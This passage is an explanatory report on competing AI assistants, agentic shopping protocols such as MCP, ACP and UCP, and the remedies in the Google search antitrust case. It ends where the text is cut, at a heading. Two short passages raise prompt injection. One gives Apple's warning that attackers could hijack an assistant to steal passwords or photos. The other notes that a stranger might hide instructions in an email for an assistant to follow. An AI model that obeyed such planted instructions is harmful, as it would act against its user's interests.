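ChatGPT cannot do much of this on an iPhone, because Apple decides what other companies' apps may access. Apple did not release the new Siri on iPhones and iPads in the European Union amid a dispute with regulators. It says they wanted rival assistants to have comparable powers, including reading and sending messages, making purchases and acting in any app. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) argues that attackers could hijack an assistant with such access and steal passwords or photos. The risk is real, but Apple also benefits from keeping these powers for Siri.

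A good Siri could cost Apple some of its income from Google, which paid it $20 billion in 2022 for searches that began on Apple's devices. If people ask Siri about running shoes instead of searching in Safari, Google has less search revenue to share with Apple. The Next Web's *Apple finally ships its AI do-over* summarizes reports that Apple pays about $1 billion a year for Gemini technology. Google also takes a risk by supplying it, since a better Siri could draw people away from Google's search engine. Losing searches about an eclipse or a concert date would make little difference to either company, since most such searches earn nothing.

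### Whose assistant is Siri?

People using Siri deal with one assistant, but several companies contribute to it. Apple supplies the brand, the device and the orchestrator. Google's part is less clear because public accounts differ. The January statement described Apple's new models as "based on" Gemini, and The Next Web describes the main one as a custom version of Gemini with about 1.2 trillion parameters (internal numbers). Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, told reporters, "The amount of the Google Assistant we use is none," as quoted in MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026).

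These accounts conflict less than they first appear to. Federighi ruled out the Gemini app, Google Search and the models Google offers its own customers, but not a model the two companies had made specially for Apple. Apple describes all five of its new models as "custom-built in collaboration with Google". Its AI chief, Amar Subramanya, said that Apple had trained four of them on proprietary data and refined them using the outputs of Gemini's most advanced models, a method called distillation. He compared the quality of the fifth and most capable model, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, to Gemini's, but the published accounts do not establish how much of that model began as Gemini.

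That fifth model also runs on Nvidia chips in Google's data centers. Apple says that no one, including Google and Apple itself, can see the requests, and it allows outside researchers to check its system. Federighi repeated the promise in Bloomberg's *Apple Downplays Concerns Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (2026). If Apple keeps it, Google supplies technology and computers for Siri without learning what iPhone owners ask. Apple also says it does not train its models on users' interactions. That may change for users who opt in, since MacRumors reports that test software for the Apple TV contains a setting to let Apple collect Siri conversations to improve its models.

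Apple's Siri app opens with Siri, but people can switch to OpenAI's ChatGPT inside it, according to *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT* (Mendes, 2026).

Siri may therefore count as part of a "single assistant" or not, depending on whether one counts by user, brand or model supplier. An iPhone owner who uses Siri for everything has one assistant for all tasks. If one counts brands, Siri and Gemini are competitors, and Google gains no users when someone chooses Siri. If one counts model suppliers, Google contributes to the assistants on both iPhones and Android phones, which together make up nearly all smartphones.

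This does not mean that one system acts for everybody. If Apple's account is right, Google cannot change how Siri behaves by updating the Gemini app, and it does not receive the data it would need to combine Siri's users with its own. Google's influence is slower: a model trained on Gemini's answers may share some of Gemini's mistakes and tendencies, and Apple may need Google again for its next generation of models. Google could then raise its price or refuse to renew the agreement, and Apple would have to find another supplier or build more of the technology itself.

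### Meta's personal superintelligence

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, set out the company's plan in *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter from July 2025. Superintelligence usually means AI that is far more capable than people at almost everything. Zuckerberg wanted each person to have an AI that knew them well and helped them pursue their own goals, and he contrasted this with using superintelligence mainly to automate work. He expected smart glasses, which can pick up what their wearer sees and hears, to become people's main computers. In January 2026 he told investors that Meta would release shopping agents to help people find products from businesses on its platforms.

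Meta controls Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and decides which outside chatbots may operate on WhatsApp. Its assistant can draw on years of information about what people like and whom they follow. If someone asks for a birthday present for a sister, Meta may already have a good idea of the sister's taste, while ChatGPT would have to ask. But Meta does not control a major phone operating system, and its apps reach most people through Apple's and Google's devices. Its glasses would let it reach people through a device of its own.

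Nearly all of Meta's revenue comes from advertising, much of it shown between posts. If an assistant summarized the day's news from friends in a minute, users would spend less time seeing ads. But this threatens Meta less than Google, because people open Instagram largely for entertainment and do not want an agent to use it for them. The assistant may even help Meta's advertising business. In December 2025 Meta began using people's conversations with Meta AI to choose the ads they see in most countries.

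### Microsoft's Copilot

Microsoft's plan centers on work. At its 2025 developer conference, it presented Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for its office software, as the "UI for AI", the user interface through which employees would use other AI tools, according to VentureBeat. In October 2025, Microsoft extended the idea to Windows, where people can start a conversation by saying "Hey Copilot", and began testing an agent that works on files stored on the computer. Like Siri, Copilot relies partly on other companies' technology. In March 2026, Microsoft announced Copilot Cowork, an agent for longer office tasks that it developed with Anthropic, the maker of Claude.

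Microsoft's Copilot is already built into the programs many people use to write documents and answer email, and it can follow an employer's existing rules about who may open which file. ChatGPT can connect to some of the same services, but an employer has to approve another supplier first. A corporate AI chief told VentureBeat anonymously that competitors would find it exceptionally hard to displace Microsoft's office software by matching its features.

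Microsoft charges for much of this software by the number of employees who use it, so it may sell fewer licenses if agents let one accountant do the work of three. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said on a podcast in December 2024 that many business applications could collapse as agents took over their functions. Microsoft can make up for lost licenses by charging for the agents, if customers buy them from Microsoft.

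### Amazon's Alexa+

Amazon announced Alexa+, a rebuilt version of its voice assistant, in February 2025 and opened it to everyone in the United States a year later. It comes free with Prime, Amazon's membership program. In one of Amazon's examples, a user asks for help with a broken oven, and Alexa+ finds a repair service online, arranges the visit and reports back. Alexa+ runs on models from Amazon and Anthropic.

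Echo speakers let people talk to Alexa+ from across a kitchen without picking up a phone. Amazon also knows what its customers have bought and where they live, so they can ask for "the same dog food as last time" without explaining further. The company has fewer advantages outside the home and shopping because it has neither a widely used phone nor a leading browser. When people go out, Alexa+ has to work through Apple's and Google's products.

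Amazon earned about $56 billion from advertising in 2024, much of it from sellers who pay to appear near the top of its search results. Those positions would be worth less if an assistant picked the best product for the customer. An assistant that searched every shop could also send customers to other retailers. Amazon can reduce both losses by deciding which products Alexa+ suggests, but people would then have reason to trust the suggestions less.

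### One assistant or several agents

These companies describe a single assistant but are releasing many agents. The agents Google listed in May 2026 include Spark for personal tasks, Daily Brief for planning the day, information agents for following a subject and an agent for making videos. Google expects people to "create, customize and manage multiple AI agents" in Search. Microsoft's Copilot Studio lets businesses build agents for particular jobs. Amazon launched a shopping assistant called Rufus before it rebuilt Alexa.

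Specialized agents have practical advantages. A company can test a travel agent on travel tasks, and the agent does not need to read its user's medical records to find a flight. A mistake also does less damage if the agent has access to only one account. But users have to know which agent to ask, and they may have to repeat themselves. If a user mentions an allergy to a recipe agent, a restaurant-booking agent may not receive that information.

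Apple hides this division from its users, who interact only with Siri while the orchestrator chooses among Siri's several models and tools. Google has begun to move the same way with Spark, and plans to let it direct smaller agents that users create. A company can therefore build many specialized agents and still offer a single assistant, as long as one program takes the requests and gives the others the information they need.

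## How an assistant searches, buys and sends messages for its user

The language model inside an assistant only produces text. To do anything else, it writes a request in a fixed format, which might include the name of a tool and the words to search for. Ordinary software reads the request, runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which then selects the next step. An assistant that books a restaurant may repeat this loop a dozen times as it reads the calendar, looks for restaurants, checks for free tables and asks its user to choose. An assistant's abilities therefore depend heavily on its tools, many of which other companies supply.

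### How an assistant finds information

Search engines use programs called crawlers to copy web pages for their indexes. Crawlers follow links from page to page and return later to look for changes. Like the index of a book, a search index records where each word appears, so the engine doesn't have to read billions of pages for every query. Modern engines also store a numerical summary of each page's meaning, which lets a search for "trainers" find a page about running shoes.

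When a user asks an assistant about running shoes for flat feet, the model writes one or more search queries, such as "best stability running shoes 2026". The assistant picks out useful passages from the pages that the search engine returns, and the model bases its answer on them, usually with links. This last step, called grounding, makes errors less likely but does not rule them out. The model can misread a review, or it can repeat a price that has gone up since the crawler copied the page.

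A company that owns its search index chooses which pages to copy, how often to revisit them and how to rank them. It also pays for all of this and needs a lot of user data to rank pages well. It is quicker to rent access to another company's search engine, which receives the assistant's query and returns results. But the supplier sees the query and controls what comes back. The assistant can reorder the results but can't use a page the supplier didn't send. The supplier can also raise its price, end the arrangement or refuse to supply the assistant at all. Google refused to supply OpenAI, though Judge Mehta has since ordered Google to share some search data with rivals.

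A company can also answer what it can from its own index and get outside help with the rest, as Neeva did. The rare queries that worried OpenAI's Nick Turley are the hardest to answer from a company's own index. Google doesn't have this problem with Gemini because it owns the largest search engine.

### Structured connections and operating a website

An assistant can act on an outside service through an interface that the service built for software, or it can operate the service's website as a person would.

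Many structured connections use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published. Tech Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Superapp Is a Bid to Own Agentic Commerce* (2026) explains how it works. A company such as Booking.com runs an MCP server, a program that gives ChatGPT a list of tools. One tool might search for hotels and require a city, dates and the number of guests. The model chooses the tool and fills in these details, and the server returns hotels and prices in a form software can easily read. Another might book the room. A mistaken search does no harm, but a booking may be impossible to reverse, so OpenAI's developer tools pause by default for the user's approval before such an action.

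OpenAI built its apps in ChatGPT on this standard, according to *Introducing apps in ChatGPT and the new Apps SDK* (2025). An app can show its own maps, menus or playlists inside the conversation. The first partners included Booking.com, Expedia, Spotify and Zillow, a property website. A user can ask for an app by name, or ChatGPT can suggest one, such as Zillow when the user mentions buying a home. On first use, ChatGPT asks the user to connect the app and explains what data its developer may receive. Zillow decides what its app can do, but OpenAI decides whether to list the app and when to suggest it. OpenAI said it might feature apps with better design and functions more prominently in its directory and in conversations.

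An agent that operates a website, as Google's Mariner did, needs no app from the owner, so it can also use the sites of small shops that will never run an MCP server. But a pop-up or a redesigned menu can confuse it. It can also have more access than the task requires, because an agent signed in to a user's account can often reach everything there, including old orders and saved addresses. An MCP server gives the agent only the tools on its list.

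Website owners also have reasons to prefer structured connections, and some block outside agents altogether. Walmart announced a structured connection called the Agent Gateway in October 2026. The company said its ordinary website could be slow and error-prone for automated programs, according to EconoTimes' *Walmart Prepares AI Shopping Gateway With Customer Purchase Controls* (2026).

### Who sells the goods and who holds the card

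In September 2025, OpenAI and the payments company Stripe released the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), a set of rules for the messages that an assistant and a shop exchange during a purchase. OpenAI used it for Instant Checkout, a feature for buying things inside ChatGPT. The documentation in OpenAI's *Agentic Commerce* sets out the steps:

1. The shop sends OpenAI its catalog, ideally once a day, with changes to prices and stock in between.
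2. The user chooses a product, and ChatGPT asks the shop to open a checkout.
3. The shop works out the tax, the delivery options and the total, and does so again if the user changes anything.
4. OpenAI asks the shop's payment company for a token, which stands in for the card number. The token works once, up to a maximum amount, and then expires.
5. The shop accepts or declines the order and charges the token.

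The shop is the merchant of record, or seller of record, meaning it makes the sale, takes the payment and handles refunds. Its name appears on the card statement, and a customer who receives the wrong size complains to the shop. According to OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec*, the customer saves a card in ChatGPT and the shop normally receives only a token in place of the card details. The shop also gets delivery details, such as a name and address, but not the conversation. It could sell a pair of shoes without learning that the buyer was training for a first marathon or had nearly chosen another brand, although OpenAI would have that information.

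Google published the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) in January 2026, after developing it with Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair, Target and Walmart. According to *Under the Hood* (Handa and Gupta, 2026), UCP addresses the problem that each shop has to build a separate connection to each assistant. Ten assistants and a thousand shops would need 10,000 connections, but only 1,010 if each company built one connection to a shared standard. Under UCP, a shop publishes a file at a standard address on its website that lists what an agent can do there, such as check out or use a discount code, and how it can pay. The agent reads the file and opens a checkout, much as ChatGPT does under ACP. In Google's own version, customers pay with Google Pay, using cards and addresses saved in Google Wallet, and the shop remains the merchant of record.

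Both standards are open, but a shop that adopts one does not automatically get a place in ChatGPT or Gemini. OpenAI accepts catalogs only from approved partners. Google requires a Merchant Center account and has limited its checkout feature to selected merchants.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) deals with proving what a customer authorized when an agent buys something on its own. It records the customer's instructions in a mandate, a cryptographically signed digital contract. *Agents of Commerce* gives the example of a customer who tells an agent to buy a particular running shoe as soon as it goes on sale. The agent asks for a top price, a size and a color, and the customer authorizes those terms. Other mandates cover the shop's side of the sale and the payment. If the wrong shoes arrive, the payment company can use the records to work out who is responsible. But a mandate does not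 establish that the agent chose well, because shoes can meet the customer's terms and still be uncomfortable.

Google has since given AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group best known for its sign-in standards, and added support for payments when no human is present. According to the alliance, members from Mastercard and Visa chair its work on payments, and members from OpenAI and Google help chair its work on how agents identify themselves. The competing assistants may therefore use the same methods to prove a customer's consent.

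| Way of buying | Seller of record | Who holds the card details | Who has the customer's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant Checkout in ChatGPT | The shop | OpenAI; the shop gets a token | The shop has the order; OpenAI also has the conversation |
| Google's checkout with UCP | The shop | Google, in Google Wallet | The shop has the order; Google also has the cart and the conversation |
| Walmart's app in ChatGPT | Walmart | Walmart | Walmart has the account and order; OpenAI has the conversation before the app opens |
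| Agent on a shop's website | The shop | Usually the shop or the user's browser | The shop has the visit and order; the assistant's maker can have a record of both |

Google tells merchants that they keep all their customer data and relationships under UCP. Even if they do, Google also gains data that only the merchant used to have. If someone puts shoes in a shop's cart and leaves, the shop knows and can advertise the same shoes to them the next day. When the cart belongs to Google, Google records the abandoned shoes. MediaPost's *Google Unveils 'Universal' Cart, Turns Web Into Marketplace* (2026) predicts that this will change how advertisers pursue customers who abandon their carts.

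### What access to mail, calendars and contacts permits

To send messages for its user, an assistant needs access to accounts that are full of other people's information. Email services commonly separate permission to read messages from permission to send them. Even permission to read is risky, because a mailbox contains receipts, medical appointments and password reset links, and anyone who can open a reset link may be able to take over another account. A calendar shows where its owner will be and with whom. A contact list lets the assistant find the right address when the user asks it to write to "my brother".

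An assistant with permission to send messages can accept an invitation for its user, cancel a dentist's appointment or tell a landlord that the user is moving out. The user cannot take a message back once someone has acted on it. A stranger might also hide instructions in an email to the user, hoping the assistant will follow them.

Many assistants reduce these risks by asking for approval before they act. Anthropic's Claude Duet, an agent that works in the background across a user's apps, needs the user's approval to buy anything, according to The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (2026). Approval protects users less if they have to give it so often that they stop reading what they approve.

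### One request from start to finish

An American runner who uses Gmail and Google's checkout might tell Gemini to "buy running shoes under $120 and tell my brother". The table follows this request, assuming Gemini asks before it pays or sends anything.

| Step | Who picks the options | Who sees the data | Who can say no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for shoes | Google, which ranks products and web pages | Google | A shop, by not listing its products |
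| Choose a pair | Gemini makes a shortlist and the runner picks from it | Google | The runner |
| Check out | The shop sets the delivery options and the total | Google and the shop | The runner or the shop |
| Pay | The runner, from the saved cards that the shop accepts | Google, the shop, the payment company and the bank | The runner, the shop, the payment company or the bank |
| Tell the brother | Gemini finds the address and writes a draft | Google, the brother and his email provider | The runner |

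It is unclear whether the runner's $120 limit includes tax and delivery. A $112 pair of shoes is under the limit, but $9 in tax and $6 for delivery would bring the total to $127. The shop can't calculate the tax until it has an address, and by then Gemini has already made its shortlist. If Gemini shows the total and waits, the runner can decide whether the extra $7 matters. An agent buying on its own would need to know in advance what the limit covers.

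The instructions for the message have similar gaps. The runner may have two brothers, or may want to share a link to the shoes but not the price. Gemini could search old emails to find out which brother runs. That brother has no say at any step, although the assistant may read messages he wrote only for the runner.

More companies would take part if the runner asked ChatGPT. ChatGPT might get some of its search results from a supplier, the shop would take the payment in its own checkout, and Google would still deliver the email if the runner had connected Gmail. Each company would see less of the request than Google does in the table, but more companies could refuse to take part.

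### Instant Checkout and its withdrawal

ChatGPT also briefly handled checkout. OpenAI launched Instant Checkout in the United States on September 29, 2025. The company said in *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025) that people could buy single items from Etsy sellers without leaving the conversation, and that more than a million Shopify merchants would follow. Merchants paid a small fee on each sale. Two weeks later, Walmart (2025) announced that its customers could soon buy this way too.

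The results disappointed Walmart. Daniel Danker, who leads its AI work, told Wired that shoppers were about a third as likely to buy when checkout was inside ChatGPT as when they were sent to Walmart's website, according to Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026).

This was not a controlled experiment. Walmart offered only a selection of its products inside ChatGPT, so the two groups may have seen different products, and people who click through to a shop may already be keener to buy. Walmart also had an interest in bringing customers back to its own checkout. But the gap was large and has a plausible explanation. Many Walmart customers add groceries to a cart throughout the week, and Instant Checkout did not connect to that cart, so someone with milk and detergent already in it would have had to order protein powder separately.

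Danker had already said on March 4, 2026 that the feature would be gone from Walmart's products within about a month. He described its replacement to investors, according to Walmart's *Morgan Stanley Technology, Media & Telecom Conference 2026* (2026). When a ChatGPT user taps a Walmart product, Walmart's own assistant, Sparky, takes over inside ChatGPT. Sparky has access to the customer's membership information and cart contents, and it selects which items to show next and in what order.

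OpenAI changed its approach for all merchants on March 24. It admitted in *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) that Instant Checkout had been less flexible than it wanted, and said that merchants would use their own checkouts while it concentrated on helping people find products. Walmart's app became available in ChatGPT the same day. Shopify's merchants now complete sales on their own websites, which open in a browser inside ChatGPT. Etsy began work on an app because it wanted more control over what its customers saw, according to Modern Retail's *Digital Marketing Redux* (2026).

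ACP is still in use, although the feature it was built for has ended. Target, Best Buy, The Home Depot and other retailers use it to send their catalogs to ChatGPT, and PayPal's *Agentic Commerce Protocol integration* guide shows developers how to take ACP payments inside a retailer's ChatGPT app. Retailers once again run the checkout and can suggest a second item. ChatGPT still determines which retailers a shopper sees first, and running the checkout doesn't help a retailer that never appears.

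### How much people buy through assistants

Companies have published little about the volume of these sales, so most of the evidence is indirect. In March 2026, Danker said that people still used the search box to find the vast majority of items they added to their carts in Walmart's app. The two products people bought most from Walmart on ChatGPT were vitamin and protein supplements. He guessed that many of these purchases came from conversations about health, such as a question about starting a weight-loss drug, and were in addition to the weekly grocery order.

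By December, Walmart found that shoppers who arrived through AI agents were more inclined to buy and that many had already decided, according to PYMNTS's *Walmart Sees Higher Conversion Rates From AI Shoppers* (2026). This is compatible with the poor results of Instant Checkout if people like to choose with an assistant and pay at a shop. It does not show that assistants increase sales, since someone who arrives ready to buy might have bought the same thing without one.

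Google is testing whether people will pay inside an assistant. The clothing company Gap agreed in March to sell directly within Gemini. On October 15, Google launched Universal Cart in the United States, with payment built into Search and the Gemini app, and it plans to bring the cart to Canada, Australia and the UK, according to Constantin (2026) in *Google launches Universal Cart in the US*. The first retailers include Nike, Sephora, Target and Walmart. The cart does not yet work in YouTube or Gmail, and Google has not disclosed what merchants pay or how it ranks their products, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google's Universal Cart reaches US Search and Gemini, but not YouTube*. In September, only 26 sites had adopted the standard behind the cart, according to Rijo (2026) in *Explaining UCP*.

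Walmart is also preparing for agents that buy without asking each time. In October it announced Agent Profiles, which let customers register an assistant in their Walmart account, much like adding an authorized user to a credit card. Customers can approve each purchase or set a spending limit, such as $50, $100 or $200. Walmart will admit assistants including Meta's shopping agent, Muse, which people had downloaded more than ten million times within about two months, according to The Straits Times. Many of those people may never let Muse buy anything. The consultancy McKinsey estimates that agents could handle as much as $1 trillion of US retail revenue by 2030, but that forecast assumes that shoppers will regularly buy through agents, which most don't yet do.

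## Defaults, paid placement and exclusive deals

A company that wants people to start with its assistant can make its own phone, as Apple does, or pay a phone maker to set the assistant as the default. Critics of such payments argue that the company that buys the default wins the market and keeps it, because most people stay with the default, their use produces data that improves the product, and the profits pay for the next default contract.

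Turley was referring to the start of this chain when he called distribution "existential" for ChatGPT. But no AI assistant has been a paid default for long, so most of the evidence comes from search engines.

### How well the argument fits search

People tend to keep defaults. In his 2024 ruling, Mehta noted that Bing handled about 80 percent of searches in Edge, Microsoft's own browser, but only about 6 percent of searches nationwide. Some of that gap may come from people who already like Microsoft's products or whose employers choose their software. In his later opinion on remedies, Mehta wrote that default effects are stronger on phones, where Google received about 95 percent of queries. But he expected a sizeable number of people to switch back to Google if a phone maker chose a rival, so a default has less effect when the product is worse.

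*Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2025), by the economist Hunt Allcott and his co-authors, separated these causes in a field experiment with about 2,350 American desktop computer users. Asking some Google users to choose a search engine from a list raised Bing's market share by only 1.1 percentage points. The researchers paid others to use Bing for two weeks. Those who accepted came to think better of it, and a third preferred to keep using it after the payments ended. When the researchers changed people's default from Google to Bing, many did not change it back.

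The effort of changing a setting therefore explains little of Google's lead on desktop computers. Many people thought better of Bing after using it, and many paid little attention to which search engine they were using. The researchers estimated that correcting beliefs about Bing and removing the obstacles to choice would raise its share by about 15 percentage points, still leaving Google with most of the market. The government's economist expected a much larger change, with more than a third of US searches moving to rivals, according to closing slides from the US Department of Justice. That estimate also covered phones and assumed remedies that the court later refused.

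Search engines that are used more collect more data. Of 3.7 million different phrases that people typed into Google or Bing during one week, 93 percent appeared only on Google and 4.8 percent only on Bing. Google's advantage is therefore greatest for rare queries, which a smaller search engine may never have received.

How much the data improves the product is less certain. Google trained a ranking model, RankEmbed, on scores from human raters and a small fraction of its search traffic, and the model improved Google's answers to rare queries. But Allcott and his co-authors estimated from Microsoft's search logs that market shares might change little if Google shared its click data with Bing. Mehta expected small search engines to benefit most, up to a point of diminishing returns. The two views are compatible because Bing already has far more data than a newcomer would.

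This link looks even weaker for chatbots. Google considered using its records of queries and clicks in the first stage of training its Gemini models, but decided that the benefit was not worth the cost. Mehta found no evidence that such data had made Gemini's answers better than those of its competitors. Search data can still help a chatbot indirectly, because chatbots need good search results to ground their answers.

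The record strongly supports the last step, from profits to the next contract. Google's advertising revenue rose from nearly $47 billion in 2014 to more than $146 billion in 2021, and several of its partners testified that they could not afford to go elsewhere. Sridhar Ramaswamy, the founder of Neeva, said that the payments "basically freeze the ecosystem in place". AI companies are in a better position than Neeva was. By the time of the 2025 hearing, OpenAI had announced it was raising another $40 billion from investors, though that money also had to cover computers and staff.

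### Why the court included AI companies

Google argued that chatbots did not belong in the case because the government had proved a monopoly only in search and the related text ads. The US District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) rejected this argument on September 2, 2025, finding that chatbots with access to search results do much the same job as a search engine when people ask for information.

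Apple's Eddy Cue, a witness for Google, gave some of the best evidence that chatbots could threaten Google Search. He testified that the number of Google searches in Safari had fallen for the first time in 22 years, probably because of chatbots. He doubted that any established search engine could compete to be Safari's default, but thought that companies such as OpenAI and Perplexity had a chance to. Apple had an interest in this argument, since a ban on Google's payments would have cost it billions of dollars a year. According to Google's own records, though, the Gemini app took few queries away from Google Search.

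The court also relied on an earlier case against Microsoft, in which the judge had extended the remedies to newer products that worked similarly to those at issue and had a reasonable chance of weakening the monopoly. Mehta thought chatbots met both conditions. Google had conceded that the court could restrict distribution of the Gemini app, and was building the same technology into Search.

The court wrote in its findings of fact that AI companies are "striving to transform chatbots" into a kind of super assistant over the long term. It based this on testimony from Turley and from Sissie Hsiao, who had run the Gemini app at Google and described it as a way to solve everyday problems. The finding supports the view that several companies are pursuing the same product, but it has little legal weight. The remedies cover chatbots because chatbots answer questions, and would cover them even if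 no company planned a super assistant.

The parties then spent months arguing about which AI products the final order should cover. The government proposed any product that uses generative AI, which would have included photo-editing tools. Google proposed a list limited largely to chatbot apps on phones. In its opinion of December 5, 2025, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia took the government's definition and added a condition from Google's proposal. One of the main purposes of a "GenAI Product" must be to answer questions on many subjects from publicly available sources.

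ChatGPT and the Gemini app clearly meet this definition, and a super-assistant would too, because answering questions is one of its main functions. The AI features in Gmail and Google Photos do not meet it, and an agent that only books flights probably would not either, even if millions of people used it to buy things. If Google divided its assistant into many specialized agents, the court might have to decide whether to judge each one separately or treat them as one product.

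### The ban on tying and the one-year limit

The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) restricts the deals Google can make for devices sold in the United States. Google may not require a phone maker to install Google Search, Chrome, Google Assistant or Gemini as a condition of licensing the Play Store or any other Google app. It may not pay a phone maker or wireless carrier to exclude a rival search engine, browser or AI product. It also may not make payment for one access point depend on whether its products are placed at another. For example, Samsung could accept money for a Google search box on the home screen and assign the power button to Perplexity without losing that money.

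Google proposed looser rules for AI, which would have let it license Google Maps to a phone maker only if the phone also came with Gemini. Its lawyers argued that Google had no market power in chatbots and that Microsoft distributed Copilot in a similar way. The court replied that Google had offered no evidence about Microsoft beyond its lawyers' statements, and that the remedies were meant to help others compete, whether or not Google kept pace with them. The court also banned conditions that aren't written into a contract, because Google could otherwise have refused to license the Play Store to a company that wouldn't install Search.

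Any contract that pays for the placement of these products must end within a year. Google preferred longer contracts that partners could leave once a year without a penalty, and it said partners wanted this choice. Mehta was skeptical because partners had usually renewed with Google without seriously considering anyone else. With a fixed end date, a rival such as OpenAI knows when to make an offer, and the phone maker has to negotiate again even to stay with Google, although Google may still make the highest offer.

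Similar rules apply to Apple. Google can pay to be the default in Safari, but it cannot make that payment depend on what Apple chooses for Siri, for private browsing or for any other iPhone. The judgment counts every phone as a separate device, even if two are the same model, so in principle Apple could sell one iPhone with Google as the default and an identical one with ChatGPT. It is less clear how these provisions apply to the Siri agreement, because they deal with placement that Google pays for, and in that agreement Apple obtains technology from Google.

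### What Google may continue to do

Most of the stronger remedies that the government and the states asked for did not survive.

| Proposal | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sell Chrome | Refused | Weak link between the illegal contracts and the need for a sale; risk of a worse browser |
| Sell Android if competition had not recovered after five years | Refused | No claim that owning Android had harmed competition in search |
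| Stop nearly all payments for search placement | Refused for now | Likely harm to phone makers, carriers and browser makers |
| Show choice screens | Refused | No proof that they increase competition; courts avoid designing products |
| Stop self-preferencing | Refused | No legal or factual basis in the case |
| Pay for a public education campaign | Refused | Poor fit with the violation; vague terms |

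The hardest question was whether to ban the payments. Mehta accepted that a ban could open up the market, but he decided against one. He feared that phone makers would keep Google as the default anyway, because it had the best search engine. Google would then keep its position and save tens of billions of dollars on Apple alone. Smaller companies that depend on the payments, especially browser makers, might have less to spend on their products. Mehta also thought that AI companies now had enough money to bid against Google. He said he was prepared to reconsider a ban if the other remedies did not restore competition.

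According to the California Lawyers Association, many critics considered this decision the most jarring part of the ruling, since the court had already found that the payments harmed competition. The criticism is persuasive because, if phone makers choose whoever pays most, an annual auction favors the company that earns most from each search, which is still Google. But a ban covering every company would also have hurt newcomers, because a start-up with a good assistant and rich investors can pay for placement on a phone too. The government's proposal avoided this problem by restricting only Google.

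About a fifth of US searches are made in downloaded copies of Chrome, where Google needs no contract to be the default. Mehta wrote that a forced sale of Chrome was not justified because lawful causes, including good engineering, had contributed too much to Google's dominance. He also doubted that a buyer could replace the security, sign-in and updates Google provides for Chrome without making the browser worse.

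A choice screen asks users to pick a search engine from a list, usually when they set up a device. This is attractive because it leaves the decision to the user. In the experiment with Bing, however, a list alone hardly changed what people used, which supports the court's doubts. People may need to try an unfamiliar product before they can judge it. That could apply even more to assistants, which become more useful as they learn about their users, but the experiment tested only search engines.

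Self-preferencing means that a company steers people towards its own products when another would serve them better. The government wanted a rule to stop Google from using YouTube, Android and Gemini to favor its own search engine or ads. The judgment doesn't include this rule and mainly restricts Google's deals with other companies. Google can still put Gemini in the Chrome toolbar, above its search results and on its own Pixel phones without paying anyone. The judgment also doesn't cover laptops that run ChromeOS, Google's operating system built around Chrome.

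### OpenAI's request for Google's search results

In the summer of 2024, OpenAI asked Google for access to its search results after having trouble with the quality of another supplier's results. Google declined. It was already supplying search results to Meta for grounding AI answers, and sold a similar service to other companies through Vertex AI, its cloud platform for developers. Vertex AI customers receive information drawn from the search results but not the ranked results, which Google withholds to protect its intellectual property. Google's refusal was lawful at the time because a company generally has no duty to supply its competitors.

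The judgment changes this for any "Qualified Competitor", a company that meets security standards, accepts audits, poses no risk to national security and shows that it plans to invest and compete in or with the market for search or search text ads. The words "or with" are meant to cover companies like OpenAI, whose chatbot competes with search engines but isn't one. Companies must renew their status every year, and the court named OpenAI, Microsoft and DuckDuckGo among those that would have no trouble doing so.

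Google must share two kinds of data at marginal cost, roughly what it costs to collect and hand over. The first is a list of the pages in its web index, with each page's address, when Google first saw and last visited it, a spam score and a device-type label. Mehta intended this as a single snapshot. OpenAI would learn which pages Google considers worth keeping, but it would still have to crawl them itself to get copies. The second is a record of what people searched for and clicked on, including the data behind RankEmbed. Google must provide this at least twice, after the government has settled how to protect people's privacy. Google does not have to reveal its ranking methods or its AI models.

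Researchers disagree about how much this will help. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a university research center, warned that the court had cut back the data remedies so far that they might not work. *US Courts Remedies Not Enough Given Google Can Continue to Pay*, published in Tech Policy Press, argues that small companies will still struggle to pay for an index, and that OpenAI built ChatGPT without Google's. The second point is weaker than it looks, because ChatGPT became popular for writing and conversation, while Turley's complaint concerned search, where OpenAI still depended on suppliers.

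Syndication, in which one company supplies search results for another to show to its own users, should help sooner. A qualified company can get a five-year license to Google's ranked web results, along with maps, images and some other features, at prices no higher than any other customer pays. Google must send the results in real time, and it can keep or use the queries only as far as its least intrusive existing contract allows. It cannot require a list of links or a "Powered by Google" label, so ChatGPT could work the results into its own answers, though OpenAI could not use them to train its models.

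A company may use Google for at most 40 percent of its US queries in the first year and a smaller share after that, to encourage companies to build their own search engines. The court has not yet decided how to count queries. If every message to ChatGPT counts, 40 percent is generous, because a request to rewrite a letter, for example, needs no search. If only searches count, OpenAI might soon reach the limit, since Turley said that more than half of what people wanted depended on rare queries.

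The other limit is that Google has to answer only queries from human users in the United States, not "synthetic" ones. Mehta described synthetic queries as made-up searches a company runs to test and improve its own search engine. When a person asks ChatGPT about running shoes, the model writes the search itself, but a human wanted the answer. An agent that checks twenty websites every morning is harder to classify, because its user may have made the request months earlier.

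Google also keeps an advantage in grounding, the use of retrieved information to support a model's answers. Gemini uses FastSearch, which finds fewer pages than Google Search but is faster. The court did not require Google to syndicate FastSearch results, and the government had not asked the court to stop Google from turning away Vertex AI customers. OpenAI can therefore obtain the search results that Google prepares for people, but it has no right to FastSearch results.

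A Technical Committee of five experts helps the government enforce the judgment. The federal government, one group of states and Google each choose a member, and these three choose the other two. The committee can interview Google's employees and examine its source code, and Google pays its costs. It reports every three months for the first three years and every six months after that. The judgment lasts six years, more than twice as long as ChatGPT had existed when the court ruled.

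### Paying for Gemini's place on Samsung phones

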